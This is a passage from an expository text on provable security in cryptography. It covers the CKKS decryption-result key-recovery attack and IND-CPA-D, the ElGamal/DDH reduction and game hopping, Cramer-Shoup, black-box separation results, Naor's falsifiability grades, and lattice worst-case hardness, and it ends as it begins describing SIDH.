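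An adversary can also break some protocols by running two sessions at once. Suppose Alice and Bob share a MAC key, and each can challenge the other to prove their identity by returning the correct tag on a random number. Eve contacts Bob, claims to be Alice and receives the number r. She can't compute the tag, so she opens a second session with Bob and challenges him with r. Bob sends the tag, and Eve returns it to him in the first session. The MAC is still secure, and Eve would have failed if Bob had run only one session at a time.

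Canetti's *universal composability* framework (2001) deals with this by including a protocol's surroundings in the definition of security. An algorithm called the environment gives the honest parties their inputs, receives their outputs and communicates with the adversary throughout. It must determine whether it is interacting with the real protocol or an ideal version, in which a trusted party does the work and a simulator takes the adversary's place. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary, there is a simulator such that no efficient environment can tell the two apart. Canetti proved that such a protocol remains secure inside a larger system, whatever else is running, provided that other protocols don't use its keys. (Sessions that share a key, like Bob's two, count as one protocol.) Canetti and Fischlin showed that two parties can't meet this definition even for committing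 to a hidden value, the digital equivalent of handing over a sealed envelope, without some trusted setup, such as a random string whose origin both accept.

### A missing power: the case of CKKS

*Homomorphic* encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data without the key. Goldwasser-Micali encryption allows a limited form of this, since multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of 0 if the encrypted bits agree and of 1 if they differ. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any computation, so a cloud company could analyse medical records it can't read. No homomorphic scheme can be secure against CCA2, because the adversary can compute on the challenge ciphertext and ask for the decryption of the result. Designers therefore usually aimed for IND-CPA.

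The CKKS scheme, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, met that definition under a standard assumption. But Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that an eavesdropper who sees decrypted results can recover the secret key.

A simplified secret-key version, in which the key is a list s of secret numbers, is enough to explain the attack. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random list a of the same length, multiplies the matching entries of s and a, adds up the products, and then adds m and a small random error e. The ciphertext consists of a and b, where b is the remainder when this total is divided by a public number q. Someone with the key can subtract the products, which leaves m + e. Most such schemes scale up the message so that rounding removes e. CKKS leaves the error in because measurements and statistics contain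 errors anyway, and this makes long computations much more efficient.

With q = 97 and the key (s₁, s₂) = (5, 12), a sender encrypting 20 picks a = (3, 7). Then 3·5 + 7·12 = 99, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 97. With an error of 1, b is 2 + 20 + 1 = 23, and decryption subtracts the 2 to give 21. An eavesdropper who sees both b and the decrypted result subtracts 21 from 23 and learns that 3s₁ + 7s₂ leaves remainder 2. From a second ciphertext with a = (10, 4) and its decryption, the eavesdropper learns that 10s₁ + 4s₂ leaves remainder 1. The only key that satisfies both conditions is (5, 12).

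Someone who knew that the message was 20 but didn't have the decrypted result would get 3 instead of 2, because of the error. Solving many such equations with small unknown errors is the *learning with errors* problem, and CKKS's IND-CPA proof assumes that a version of it is hard. Each decrypted result removes the error from one equation, and equations without errors can be solved with ordinary linear algebra.

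Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib, with computations such as variances and logistic functions. They ran each setting 100 times, and in most settings the attack found the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute. By the usual estimates, the parameters offered well over 256 bits of security. The failures came from extremely large values. Li and Micciancio describe a slower, polynomial-time attack for these values but did not implement it.

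Stehlé (2024), in *Attacks Against the CPA-D Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, asks why anyone would make a confidential result public. Li and Micciancio give the example of a service that pools encrypted records from several hospitals and sends approved statistics to an investigator. If the investigator can also see the ciphertext a statistic came from, one legitimate average could expose every patient's record.

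### Repairing the definition

Li and Micciancio's definition, IND-CPA-D, extends IND-CPA to an eavesdropper who also sees some decrypted results. The adversary submits pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second, depending on a hidden bit. The adversary can also have the challenger compute on the ciphertexts and decrypt the results, but only if the correct result is the same for both values of the bit. For example, after submitting (1, 3) and (3, 1), it may see the decrypted sum, which should be 4 either way. Unlike a CCA adversary, it can't request the decryption of ciphertexts it made itself.

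Li and Micciancio proved that IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA for a scheme that always decrypts correctly. The adversary already knows that the sum is 4, so it learns nothing from seeing it. With CKKS it might see 4.003, where the last digits depend on the errors. The developers of PALISADE, another of the libraries, responded that IND-CPA might be too weak for "some special practical applications" of approximate schemes, and considered the matter settled for exact schemes.

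Schemes that designers call exact can still occasionally decrypt wrongly. Suppose a scheme encodes m as 1000m and rounds the decrypted value to the nearest thousand. An adversary takes an encryption of 0 whose error is 7 and adds copies of it together. With 71 copies the error is 497, which rounds to 0, but with 72 it is 504, which rounds to 1000 and gives a decrypted result of 1. The adversary then knows that the original error was 7 and has an exact equation in the key. *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, published by Checri, Sirdey and colleagues in 2024, used decryption errors to recover keys from a simple scheme of Regev's and showed that the attack extends to the basic forms of BFV, BGV and TFHE, three of the main exact schemes. Stehlé, who presented attacks by another team that year, argued against singling out CKKS.

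Some of these attacks make a scheme perform computations beyond those its parameters were meant for. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024), including Micciancio, consider this a misuse of the libraries and propose security definitions tied to the intended application. That is reasonable if the software enforces the limits. If users have to enforce them, the proof depends on users doing so correctly, and an attacker may be able to influence what they do.

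Repairs to the schemes have drawbacks. For CKKS, Li and Micciancio considered adding fresh noise to each decrypted result, but an adversary could request the same decryption many times and average the noise away. *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Nürnberger, 2024) presented a version that rounds off the digits the error has affected. For exact schemes, designers can make wrong decryptions negligibly rare, but this makes the schemes slower. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* explains that tolerating a few errors saves considerable time and memory.

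Making errors rare doesn't always make a scheme secure. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, attacked a fast method for bootstrapping, the step that refreshes a ciphertext before its error grows too large. They recovered the key within ten minutes from every existing version of the method, even when the chance of a bootstrapping failure was negligible. They also found a repair that adds almost no overhead, but argued that IND-CPA-D itself is too weak for some applications, even against a passive adversary. Converting ciphertexts between schemes can also introduce weaknesses. Santato and Zanotto (2026), in *How (not) to Switch FHE Schemes*, give conditions under which a system that does this meets IND-CPA-D, and show that PEGASUS, a construction for switching from CKKS to an exact scheme, does not meet the definition.

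## The reduction: turning an attacker into a problem solver

After a designer fixes the game and the adversary's powers, the remaining step is to write the reduction, an algorithm that uses a successful adversary to solve a hard problem. This algorithm, called the solver, acts as the challenger in the game. ElGamal encryption has one of the shortest proofs of this kind.

### ElGamal encryption

ElGamal turns the Diffie-Hellman key exchange into a public-key scheme. It uses a group of prime order q. Here, the group consists of q numbers that are all powers of one number g, and every product is replaced by its remainder after division by a prime p. If p = 23 and g = 2, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat, so q = 11.

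The recipient picks a secret a and publishes g^a. To encrypt a message m, which must be one of the q numbers, the sender picks a random b and sends the pair (g^b, g^(ab)·m). The sender computes g^(ab) by raising the public key to the power b. The recipient computes it by raising g^b to the power a, then divides the second number in the pair by it to recover m.

With a = 3, the public key is 8. To encrypt 6 with b = 5, the sender computes 2⁵ = 9, 8⁵ = 16 and 16·6 = 4, all modulo 23, so the ciphertext is (9, 4). The recipient computes 9³ = 16 and recovers 6, the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 16.

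### The decisional Diffie-Hellman problem

Anyone who could compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b could read the message. But assuming that this is hard isn't enough, because g^(ab) might be hard to compute and still easy to recognise or learn something about. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the *decisional Diffie-Hellman problem* (DDH) is hard. In this problem, an algorithm receives g^a, g^b and a third number Z, and has to say whether Z is g^(ab) or a random member of the group. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "real" when Z is g^(ab) and when Z is random.

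Katz, Staub and colleagues (2004) point out in *Lecture 9*, notes from a University of Maryland course, that DDH is easy if the group contains all the non-zero remainders modulo p. Applying the fast test for squares to g^a and g^b shows whether a and b are odd or even, and so whether g^(ab) is a square. The real g^(ab) always matches this prediction and a random Z matches it half the time, which gives an advantage of 1/2. Yet finding a from g^a is believed to be hard in this group. The usual remedy is to choose p = 2q + 1, with q also prime, and use only the squares. The toy group is of this type, with 23 = 2·11 + 1.

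### The proof

Suppose some adversary wins the IND-CPA game against ElGamal. The solver receives A = g^a, B = g^b and Z, but not a or b, and proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the adversary A as the public key.
2. The adversary submits two messages, m₀ and m₁.
3. The solver tosses a coin to choose one of them, m, and returns the ciphertext (B, Z·m).
4. The adversary guesses which message the solver chose. If the guess is right, the solver answers "real", and otherwise "random".

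If Z = g^(ab), the ciphertext is (g^b, g^(ab)·m), exactly what an honest sender would produce from the public key g^a. The adversary is therefore playing the real game and wins with its usual probability.

If Z is random, the ciphertext contains no information about m. In the toy group, as Z runs through the eleven members, Z·6 takes each of the eleven values once, and so does Z·3. Multiplying by Z works like a one-time pad, so the adversary guesses right exactly half the time, whatever it does. The solver's advantage is therefore

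> |Pr[solver answers "real" when Z = g^(ab)] − Pr[solver answers "real" when Z is random]| = |Pr[adversary wins] − 1/2|,

and the right-hand side is the adversary's own advantage. An adversary that wins 60 percent of the time gives a solver that answers "real" for 60 percent of real triples and 50 percent of random ones. If DDH is hard, no efficient adversary can have more than a negligible advantage.

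The converse also holds, as Cramer and Shoup (1998) note in *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack*. An adversary that can solve DDH can break ElGamal by dividing the second half of the challenge ciphertext by m₀ and testing whether the result is g^(ab). So ElGamal is IND-CPA secure exactly when DDH is hard.

### What to check in a reduction

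An adversary's success rate in the real game may not carry over to a different one, so the solver must supply the same inputs, with the same probabilities, as the real challenger would. The inputs match exactly when Z = g^(ab). When Z is random, the adversary receives a ciphertext that an honest sender would almost never produce. It may behave strangely, but the proof relies only on the fact that it can't do better than random guessing.

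The solver must also take about as long as the adversary. The solver here adds a coin toss and a multiplication to the adversary's running time. If it needed 2^80 extra steps, a fast attack on ElGamal would only give a slow attack on DDH, which might not contradict what people believe about DDH.

Finally, the solver has to work without knowing a or b. It doesn't need a because this game has no decryption requests, and it doesn't need b because B and Z already supply every part of the ciphertext that depends on b.

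### Changing the game in small steps

These checks become harder in longer proofs. *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* recounts that early proofs presented a complete reduction, then argued in a single step that the adversary's view was almost the same as in a real attack. That argument was technical and error-prone. Shoup recommends *game hopping*, which starts from the real game and changes one detail at a time until the adversary plainly can't do better than guessing. The proof bounds how much each change can affect the adversary's chance of winning, then adds up the bounds.

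The proof for ElGamal needs only one hop, from the real game to one in which the challenger multiplies the message by a random group member. Hashed ElGamal, which encrypts bit strings, needs two. The sender hashes g^(ab) to a string and combines it with the message as in a one-time pad. The first hop replaces g^(ab) with a random group member, and an adversary that could distinguish the two games would solve DDH. The second replaces the hash of that member with a random string, which requires an assumption about the hash function. The message is then encrypted with a true one-time pad, so the adversary's advantage in the original game is at most the sum of an advantage against DDH and an advantage against the hash function.

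Other hops use two games that are identical unless some rare event happens. The adversary's chances of winning the two games then differ by at most the probability of that event. Baignères (2007), in *Provable Security in Cryptography*, gives an example common in proofs about block ciphers. With a fixed key, a block cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, but a random function, which is easier to analyse, occasionally does. An adversary can tell them apart only if it sees a repeat. For 128-bit blocks and k queries, the probability of a repeat is at most k²/2^129. After 2^40 queries, about a trillion, this bound is 2^-49, or roughly 2 × 10^-15.

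A proof may also rewrite a game without changing any probability, to prepare for the next hop. Small steps like these are easier for both people and computers to check. *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs* (Nowak, 2007) verifies the proofs for ElGamal and hashed ElGamal in a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step.

### From one message to many

The ElGamal proof covers one challenge ciphertext, but people encrypt many messages under the same public key. Suppose the adversary submits k pairs of messages, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. Cryptographers extend the proof to this case with a *hybrid argument*, a chain of games in which each game switches one more pair from its first message to its second. With three pairs, the first game encrypts the first message of each pair, and the next three games switch the first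 pair, then the second, then the third.

Suppose the adversary answers "second" 20 percent of the time at the start of this chain and 80 percent at the end. The difference of 60 percentage points is spread over three steps, so the average step accounts for 20. A single-message adversary can pick one of the steps at random and put its own challenge ciphertext in that position. It encrypts the other messages itself with the public key or, in secret-key encryption, requests their encryptions, which the IND-CPA game allows. On average it achieves a third of the original difference.

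With k messages, the loss is a factor of k. If no efficient adversary has an advantage above 2^-60 against one message, the argument guarantees only that the advantage against 2^20 (about a million) messages is at most 2^-40. This loss does not show up in the asymptotic definition, because a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

For ElGamal, the solver can avoid losing the factor of k. It picks random numbers s and t and computes B^s·g^t and Z^s·A^t. If Z is g^(ab), these two values form a fresh real triple with A; otherwise they are random and independent. By repeating this with new s and t for each message, the solver can encrypt all k messages from one DDH triple.

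A similar question arises when there are many users. In *Public-Key Encryption in a Multi-user Setting*, Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali proved that security for one user implies security for many, and found reductions with smaller losses for ElGamal and Cramer-Shoup. The problem is harder if the adversary may steal some users' private keys, because the solver can't hand over a key it lacks. A simple solver guesses in advance which user the adversary will attack without stealing that user's key, and with n users it guesses right with probability 1/n. In *Count Corruptions, Not Users*, Bellare, Riepel and colleagues (2024) reduced the usual loss factor from n to the number of keys stolen, which is much smaller in practice.

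### Answering decryption queries without the key

In a chosen-ciphertext proof, the solver faces the same obstacle with every decryption query. ElGamal itself can't meet the adaptive definition, because doubling the second half of the ciphertext (9, 4) gives (9, 8), which decrypts to 12, twice the original message. But even for a scheme that resists this attack, the ElGamal solver couldn't decrypt, because it doesn't know a. Refusing to answer would make the adversary's view differ from the real game. If the solver did know a, it could solve DDH without the adversary by checking whether B^a equals Z.

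Naor and Yung solved this problem in *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks*. In their scheme, the sender encrypts the message twice, under two public keys, and attaches a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that both ciphertexts contain the same message without revealing it. The solver can then put its hard problem into one key, generate the other key itself, and use that one to decrypt. The scheme resists lunchtime attacks, and Dolev, Dwork and Naor later built one that resists adaptive attacks. Cramer and Shoup call all such schemes completely impractical, because general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs require so much computation.

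In Cramer and Shoup's proof, the solver has a complete private key. Katz and colleagues build the scheme in stages, starting with an ElGamal variant that has two public bases, g₁ and g₂. The private key consists of the numbers x and y, and the public key is h = g₁^x·g₂^y. The sender picks a random r and sends u = g₁^r, v = g₂^r and h^r·m. The recipient computes u^x·v^y, which equals the mask h^r, and divides h^r·m by it to recover m.

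For this scheme, it helps to restate DDH as the problem of deciding, given four numbers g₁, g₂, u and v, whether u is the same power of g₁ as v is of g₂. The solver uses the given g₁ and g₂ as bases but picks x and y itself, so it can decrypt. It puts the given u and v in the challenge ciphertext and computes the mask as u^x·v^y.

In the toy group, let g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 3, and let the solver's key be (x, y) = (4, 2), which gives h = 6. Ten other keys, including (1, 1) and (9, 0), also give h = 6, so the adversary can't tell which one the solver has. If u = 2² = 4 and v = 3² = 9, the exponents match, so the ciphertext is genuine and all eleven keys produce the same mask, 13. If u = 2² = 4 and v = 3³ = 4, the exponents differ, and each of the eleven keys produces a different mask. For example, (4, 2), (1, 1) and (9, 0) produce 2, 16 and 13. In this case the mask hides the message like a one-time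 pad, even from an adversary with unlimited computing power.

This argument fails if decryption queries reveal which of the eleven keys the solver has. A query with matching powers reveals nothing, since all eleven keys give the same answer, but one with mismatched powers would. The next stage therefore adds a check. The recipient has a second secret pair, s and t, and publishes c = g₁^s·g₂^t. The sender includes c^r in the ciphertext, and the recipient rejects the ciphertext unless that value equals u^s·v^t. When the powers don't match, the adversary can only guess the right check value. The chance that any of k such queries passes the check is at most k/(q − k), or about 2^-196 for 2^60 queries and a q of about 2^256.

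This version resists CCA1 attacks. An adversary in the adaptive game could still double the masked message in the challenge ciphertext, because the check value doesn't depend on it. The full Cramer-Shoup scheme ties the check value to a hash of the rest of the ciphertext, so an altered ciphertext fails the check. The scheme needs only a few exponentiations, and Cramer and Shoup knew of no earlier scheme that was both practical and provably secure against adaptive attacks under a standard assumption. Proofs of security against adaptive attacks are easy to get wrong, and the original proof for OAEP, a widely used padding method for RSA, failed to establish it.

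### When no reduction can exist

All these solvers treat the adversary as a *black box*, giving it inputs and reading its outputs without examining its code, so one proof covers every adversary. But some researchers have shown that, for certain pairs of problems, a black-box reduction of a given type can't exist unless the supposedly hard problem is easy. They typically assume that such a reduction exists, then show how to simulate the adversary's answers to its calls without one. The reduction and these simulated answers together form an algorithm that solves the hard problem.

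Anyone who can factor N can break RSA, but whether the reverse is true is a long-standing open question. The reverse is true for Rabin's signature scheme, where each square has four square roots and the signer may return one that the attacker didn't already have. With RSA and e = 3, each number has only one cube root, so an attacker who cubes a number and asks for the cube root gets the same number back.

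*Breaking RSA May Not Be Equivalent to Factoring*, by Boneh and Venkatesan, shows how to remove the oracle from an algorithm that factors N with the help of an oracle for cube roots, or for roots with some other small exponent. For example, the cube root of 13 modulo 55 is 7. Suppose the algorithm factors 55 by requesting this root and subtracting 2, which gives the factor 5. Without the oracle, one can call the cube root x and divide the polynomial x³ − 13 by x − 2. The remainder is 2³ − 13 = −5, which also reveals the factor 5.

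Longer calculations require repeated divisions, as in Euclid's algorithm for finding a common divisor. If the original calculation reveals a factor, its result is zero modulo one of the two primes but not the other. The divisions then give different results for the two primes, and an intermediate result shares a factor with N. Boneh and Venkatesan remove the oracle calls one by one in this way until they have an ordinary factoring algorithm.

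Each removal multiplies the work, so the theorem covers only calculations with few oracle calls, at most roughly the logarithm of the running time. It also requires the reduction to only add, subtract, multiply and test for zero after the first call. A reduction that manipulated the individual bits of the oracle's answers might still work. *RSA+* (2023) notes that one lemma wrongly assumes that certain polynomials can never be factored modulo a prime. This doesn't affect e = 3, but for e = 7 the lemma is false modulo 23, for example.

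In *Breaking RSA Generically is Equivalent to Factoring*, Aggarwal and Maurer give evidence on the other side by proving that any efficient attack on RSA that uses only arithmetic and equality tests can be turned into an efficient factoring algorithm. This is compatible with Boneh and Venkatesan's result, which restricts the reduction and treats the attacker as an oracle whose workings are hidden. Aggarwal and Maurer instead restrict the attacker, and their factoring algorithm reads the formulas in the attacker's program. Neither result rules out an attack that breaks RSA by manipulating bits and leaves factoring hard.

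### What a missing reduction means

Boneh and Venkatesan stress that they found no weakness in RSA and that breaking it is probably intractable even if it is easier than factoring. Their theorem rules out one type of proof that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. Designers can still assume directly that the RSA problem is hard and prove schemes secure on that basis, as many do.

Evidence that factoring is hard isn't necessarily evidence that RSA is secure. If someone found a fast way to take cube roots modulo N without factoring it, RSA with e = 3 would be broken even if factoring remained hard. Boneh and Venkatesan mention attacks by Håstad and Coppersmith that decrypt certain RSA messages without factoring N. These attacks need special conditions, such as related messages, so they are weak evidence about the general problem.

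Some schemes have no reduction to a well-studied problem. Baignères writes that the strongest argument for AES, the US government's standard block cipher, is that nobody has managed to break it. As a warning, he cites the Chor-Rivest cryptosystem, which withstood almost 15 years of attempts before Serge Vaudenay broke it. Confidence in DDH also comes largely from failed attempts to solve it, but reductions make those attempts count as evidence for every scheme based on DDH, so analysts don't have to start again with each one.

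## The hardness assumption: what makes one acceptable

A reduction still relies on an unproven assumption that some problem, such as DDH, is hard. A sceptic may ask what the proof achieves, since the designer could instead have assumed that the scheme is secure.

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) illustrates the same worry with a story. Alice tells her colleague Bob that she has designed a signature scheme with very short signatures. The scheme uses a new function and a new hash, and its security rests on the assumption that someone who has seen many signatures still can't produce another. Bob can't tell how this differs from assuming that the scheme is secure.

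Goldreich calls the sceptic's question "the devil's argument" and answers that simple assumptions are easier to judge. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and everyone has met such processes. Security definitions are much more complicated and may even be contradictory, so that no scheme could meet them. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, which must convince a sceptical verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. These requirements seem to conflict, and when the definition first appeared, researchers wondered whether any hard problem had such proofs. Goldreich still knows of no intuitive reason to think any does. People believe it because a theorem shows that such proofs exist if one-way functions do.

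A simple assumption can also support many schemes at once. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* describes the ideal as finding the minimal assumption for a task, then proving a scheme secure under it. For digital signatures, that minimum is known to be the existence of one-way functions, which is both necessary and sufficient for secure signatures to exist.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained that cryptographers were producing a growing number of complicated assumptions, some of them hard to separate from the schemes they supported. Their main principle is that an assumption should be independent of the construction. Factoring meets this standard because a mathematician can work on it without having heard of RSA, whereas Alice's assumption fails because her scheme is the only reason to study it.

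### Naor's classification

Naor ranked assumptions by how much work it takes to confirm that they are false. In his setup, the designer publishes a challenge and takes no further part until someone submits a solution, which a referee checks. If the assumption is false, someone must be able to solve the challenge almost always, in little more time than it takes to break the assumption. A solution must also show that the assumption is false.

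An assumption can be false because of rare weak cases. Suppose we assume that no fast algorithm factors a random 2048-bit number with probability above 2^-40, and someone finds a way to factor one such number in every 2^39. The assumption is false, but a single random number published as a challenge would almost never be weak. The designer could publish 2^40 numbers instead, but the list would fill about 280 terabytes. Naor's grades depend on whether a challenge can avoid this problem. In the table, ε is the success probability that the assumption rules out.

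| Grade | What the referee's work may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | log(1/ε), which is 40 here | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | 1/ε, which is 2^40 here | The RSA problem |
| Somewhat falsifiable | 1/ε and the attacker's running time | Security of a given signature scheme |
| None of these | No known check | Knowledge of exponent |

For factoring, the designer publishes a hash function and a target value. A solution is any pair of primes of the right length whose product hashes to the target. Nobody has to list the huge set of numbers that hash to the target, and if weak numbers exist, the set very probably contains some. The solver has to search this set, but the referee only checks that two numbers are prime, multiplies them and computes one hash.

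The same trick doesn't work for the RSA problem. Most numbers in such a set aren't products of two large primes, and taking roots is easy for some of them, such as primes. Factoring a number shows whether it has the right form, but finding a root doesn't, so the designer has to generate the numbers individually and publish the whole list.

An attacker on a signature scheme may adapt each request to earlier replies, and Naor knew of no fixed challenge that could replace this exchange. The referee therefore has to generate a key, run the attacker's program, answer its requests and see whether it produces a forgery, repeating this about 1/ε times. Naor put block ciphers such as AES in the same grade. He thought the most important open problem in his scheme was to find an equally fast cipher with a short challenge.

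The *knowledge-of-exponent* assumption is different in kind. In the toy group with p = 23 and g = 2, let h = 8. An algorithm receives g and h and has to output a pair consisting of both numbers raised to the same power, such as 2⁵ = 9 and 8⁵ = 16. The obvious method is to pick the exponent first, and the assumption is that there is no other method. More precisely, every efficient algorithm that outputs such pairs has a companion, another efficient algorithm that outputs the same pairs together with the exponent. To refute this, a critic would have to show that some efficient algorithm that outputs such pairs has no companion. Running the algorithm can't show that, because a companion may exist that nobody has found.

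Cryptographers now usually call an assumption falsifiable if an efficient referee can play the game and tell who won. This definition covers all three of Naor's grades, and it is broad enough to include the assumption "Alice's scheme is secure". Answering the sceptic therefore also requires Goldwasser and Kalai's rule. Naor himself warned that his classification doesn't account for how long people have tried to break an assumption, though he hoped that public challenges would create a record of such attempts.

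### Short proofs and the theorem of Gentry and Wichs

Some useful tools seem to need assumptions that are not falsifiable even in the broad sense. Suppose a cloud company wants to convince a customer that it ran a long computation correctly. It could send a *succinct non-interactive argument*, or SNARG, which is a single message much shorter than the evidence behind it. Both parties use a public string generated in advance. The argument is *adaptively sound* if no efficient cheater can get a false statement accepted, even by choosing the statement after seeing the public string.

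In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that no black-box reduction can base the adaptive soundness of a general-purpose SNARG on a falsifiable assumption, unless the assumption is false. Their proof needs a supply of statements whose truth is very hard to determine, though anyone can generate true ones along with the evidence for them. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Because the proofs are so short, they give an observer little help in telling true statements from false ones. Gentry and Wichs deduce that a cheater with unlimited computing power could attach accepted proofs to false statements in such a way that no efficient algorithm can tell the results from true statements with honest proofs.
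2. A black-box reduction has to work with any successful cheater, so with this one it would win the game that defines the assumption.
3. Now replace the cheater with an efficient program that generates true statements and proves them honestly. Neither the reduction nor the referee can tell the difference, because both are efficient, so the reduction still wins.
4. The reduction and the honest program together form an efficient algorithm that refutes the assumption.

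The third step depends on the assumption being falsifiable. If checking who won took unlimited computing power, the referee might notice the replacement.

Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, find barriers even when the cheater must choose the false statement before seeing the public string, provided that string is shorter than the evidence. Their results rely on further hardness assumptions and apply only to restricted kinds of reduction. One covers reductions that query the cheater a fixed number of times, with all the queries chosen in advance. They observe that every known SNARG based on the ordinary, polynomial hardness of standard assumptions has a reduction that queries the cheater just once.

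Designers who want short proofs can rely on an idealised hash function or on a knowledge assumption. In *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2011) tried to make the knowledge assumption less arbitrary. The only earlier candidate without an idealised hash function relied on an elaborate assumption tailored to one protocol. They replaced it with the more general assumption that there are hash functions for which anyone who can produce a valid output must know an input that leads to it. They also showed that short proofs of knowledge essentially imply that such functions exist, so a designer who wants these proofs has to assume something similar. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it doesn't make the assumption easier to test.

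A mathematical argument can still refute a knowledge assumption. Hada and Tanaka used an assumption about an algorithm that receives g, h, g^a and h^a. They assumed that if it outputs a matching pair, it must know an exponent z for which the first number is either g^z or (g^a)^z. In 2004 Bellare and Palacio pointed out another way to produce a matching pair. The algorithm picks u and v, then outputs g^u·(g^a)^v and h^u·(h^a)^v. A companion that found z in either form would reveal a, because z would equal u + av in the first form and az would equal u + av in the second. The assumption is therefore false if finding a is hard, as everyone who uses these groups believes. Hada and Tanaka's protocol needed a new assumption that allowed for this method.

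### Search and decision

Designers also prefer *search* problems, which require computing an answer, to *decision* problems, which only require telling two things apart. Computing g^(ab) is a search problem, while recognising it, as in DDH, is a decision problem, and assuming that DDH is hard is the stronger assumption. Koblitz and Menezes distrust DDH partly because it fails in some related groups. Goldreich thinks such superficial similarity proves little, but he is also uneasy about DDH because it describes a more complicated situation than the search problem and is harder to evaluate.

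For learning with errors (LWE), the gap largely disappears. In the CKKS example, with q = 97 and the key (5, 12), the list (3, 7) gave the noisy result 3, where the exact one was 2. Suppose someone has an algorithm that can tell such noisy results from random numbers. To test whether the first secret number is 5, they pick a random number, say 10, add it to the first entry of the list to get (13, 7), and add 10·5 to the result to get 53. If the guess is right, 53 is a correct noisy result for the new list, since the exact result is 13·5 + 7·12 = 52 modulo 97. A wrong guess of 6 would add 60 instead, making the result off by 10, and because the 10 was random, the result would look random too. By testing up to 97 guesses for each secret number, on many samples, they can recover the whole key. So for a prime q of moderate size, telling noisy results from random numbers is about as hard as finding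 the key.

### From the worst case to the average case

Cryptography needs problems that are hard for randomly generated keys. A problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy almost everywhere else, which would make it useless for cryptography.

For some problems, either nearly all cases are hard or none are. One example is finding x from g^x in a fixed group. Multiplying g^x by g^r for a random r gives g^(x+r), which is a uniformly random member of the group whatever x was. Solving this new case gives x + r, and subtracting r gives x. An algorithm that solves 1 percent of cases will therefore solve any case after about a hundred attempts with different values of r, and each answer is easy to check.

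Lattices offer a stronger guarantee. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the usual hard problem is to find a nonzero point close to the origin. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that an algorithm that solves random cases of a certain lattice problem could find nonzero points fairly close to the origin in every lattice of a related dimension. Oded Regev later proved a similar result for LWE, with a reduction that requires a quantum computer. No comparable theorem covers factoring, where someone might discover that a particular way of generating primes produces weak keys. But the lattice theorems concern approximate versions of the problems that nobody has shown to be NP-hard, so the guarantee still depends on an unproven assumption.

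### Age, scrutiny and independence

Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, notes that cryptographers call an assumption "standard" once most of them trust it, though they have no strict consensus on where to draw the line. Trust comes mainly from years of failed attacks, but also from claims of success that turn out to be wrong. In May 2026, for example, a paper claimed to break several lattice schemes, including ML-KEM, the US standard for key exchange meant to resist quantum computers. According to *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026), an analysis on a specialist blog, two experts soon confirmed fatal flaws. One of them pointed out that the quantity the supposed attack computes from an ML-KEM key doesn't depend on the secret.

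In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, Barak (2017) doubts that the failure so far to find a fast factoring algorithm is much evidence that factoring is hard. He imagines that a mathematician had found fast algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms in 1977, months after the public first heard of RSA. Researchers might then have concluded that public-key encryption was impossible in principle and distrusted every later proposal. He notes that we have no strong evidence that such algorithms don't exist.

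Barak is also concerned that public-key encryption has so few separate foundations. Secret-key cryptography needs only one-way functions, which have many unrelated candidates, from standard ciphers to the problem of finding a large group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network. Public-key encryption has essentially two families of candidates. One uses factoring and discrete logarithms, and a large quantum computer would break it. The other uses lattices and error-correcting codes. If the first family is broken, nearly all reductions in public-key cryptography will depend on the second.

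A *combiner* uses two schemes together so that an attacker has to break both. This helps only if their hardness assumptions are likely to fail separately. Wikström regards factoring and lattice problems as fairly independent, but not factoring and discrete logarithms.

He also describes a way to damage trust in an assumption without breaking it. Suppose Jenny secretly discovers a fast factoring algorithm. She can publish a zero-knowledge proof that she has solved either factoring or the shortest-vector problem in lattices, without revealing which. If people had given each problem a one in a thousand chance of being solved, they must now raise each estimate to about one in two. A contract signed with a lattice-based scheme becomes doubtful as evidence even though nobody can forge it. The scheme's security proof is still correct, but signatures serve their purpose only if third parties believe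 the assumption.

### SIDH: a broken assumption about extra information

Supersingular isogeny Diffie-Hellman (SIDH) was a key exchange that Jao and De Feo proposed in 2011 to resist quantum computers. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, and *isogenies*, which are maps between curves that respect this addition. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret sequence of isogenies to a new curve and publishes that curve. To agree on a key, each then repeats their own sequence starting from the other's curve. This requires extra information, so they also publish where their secret isogenies send certain points.

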